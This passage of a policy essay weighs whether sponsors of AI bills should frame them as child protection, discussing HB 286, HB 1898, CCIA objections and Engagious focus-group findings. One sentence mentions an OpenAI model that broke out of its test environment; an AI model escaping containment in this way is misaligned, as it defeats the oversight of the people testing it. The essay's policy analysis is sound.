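Some supporters of AI rules object to choosing a frame for its political appeal. A sponsor who is worried about catastrophic risk but talks only about children is being selective at best, and colleagues who notice will trust the next bill less. Schultz's remark that HB 286 went beyond protecting children shows the practical danger. Once a sponsor presents a bill as child protection, opponents can treat its other provisions as smuggled in.

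Opponents can also use the frame as a standard for judging the bill. The CCIA said it shared the Tennessee sponsor's concern for young people, then urged legislators to reject a bill "not adequately tailored to this objective". Much of HB 1898 dealt with something other than child safety, so it was poorly tailored to that objective.

More seriously, a new purpose can change the duties. For example, CAISI focuses on "demonstrable risks", Trump's June 2026 order bases its threshold only on hacking ability, and Idaho's chatbot law exempts business systems.

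The best reply is that many measures do have more than one purpose. HB 286 contained a separate plan for children with its own duties, which California's law lacks. The announcement, *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, stated both aims openly. A new name doesn't always change the work, either. AISI started a fund for alignment research after it became a "security" institute.

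Sponsors may also be able to win support without hiding the larger risk. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI to groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one sequence worked with every group. The sequence started with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment, and ended with possible catastrophes. The groups did not reject the catastrophic part, though focus groups can't show how many votes such a message would win.

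The objection is therefore strong only when the frame has changed a bill's definitions, not just its title or the order of the arguments. A drafter can check by reading the bill without its title and preamble. The frame has done little harm if the definitions still cover the risk that prompted the bill and the duties still fall on the people able to reduce it.
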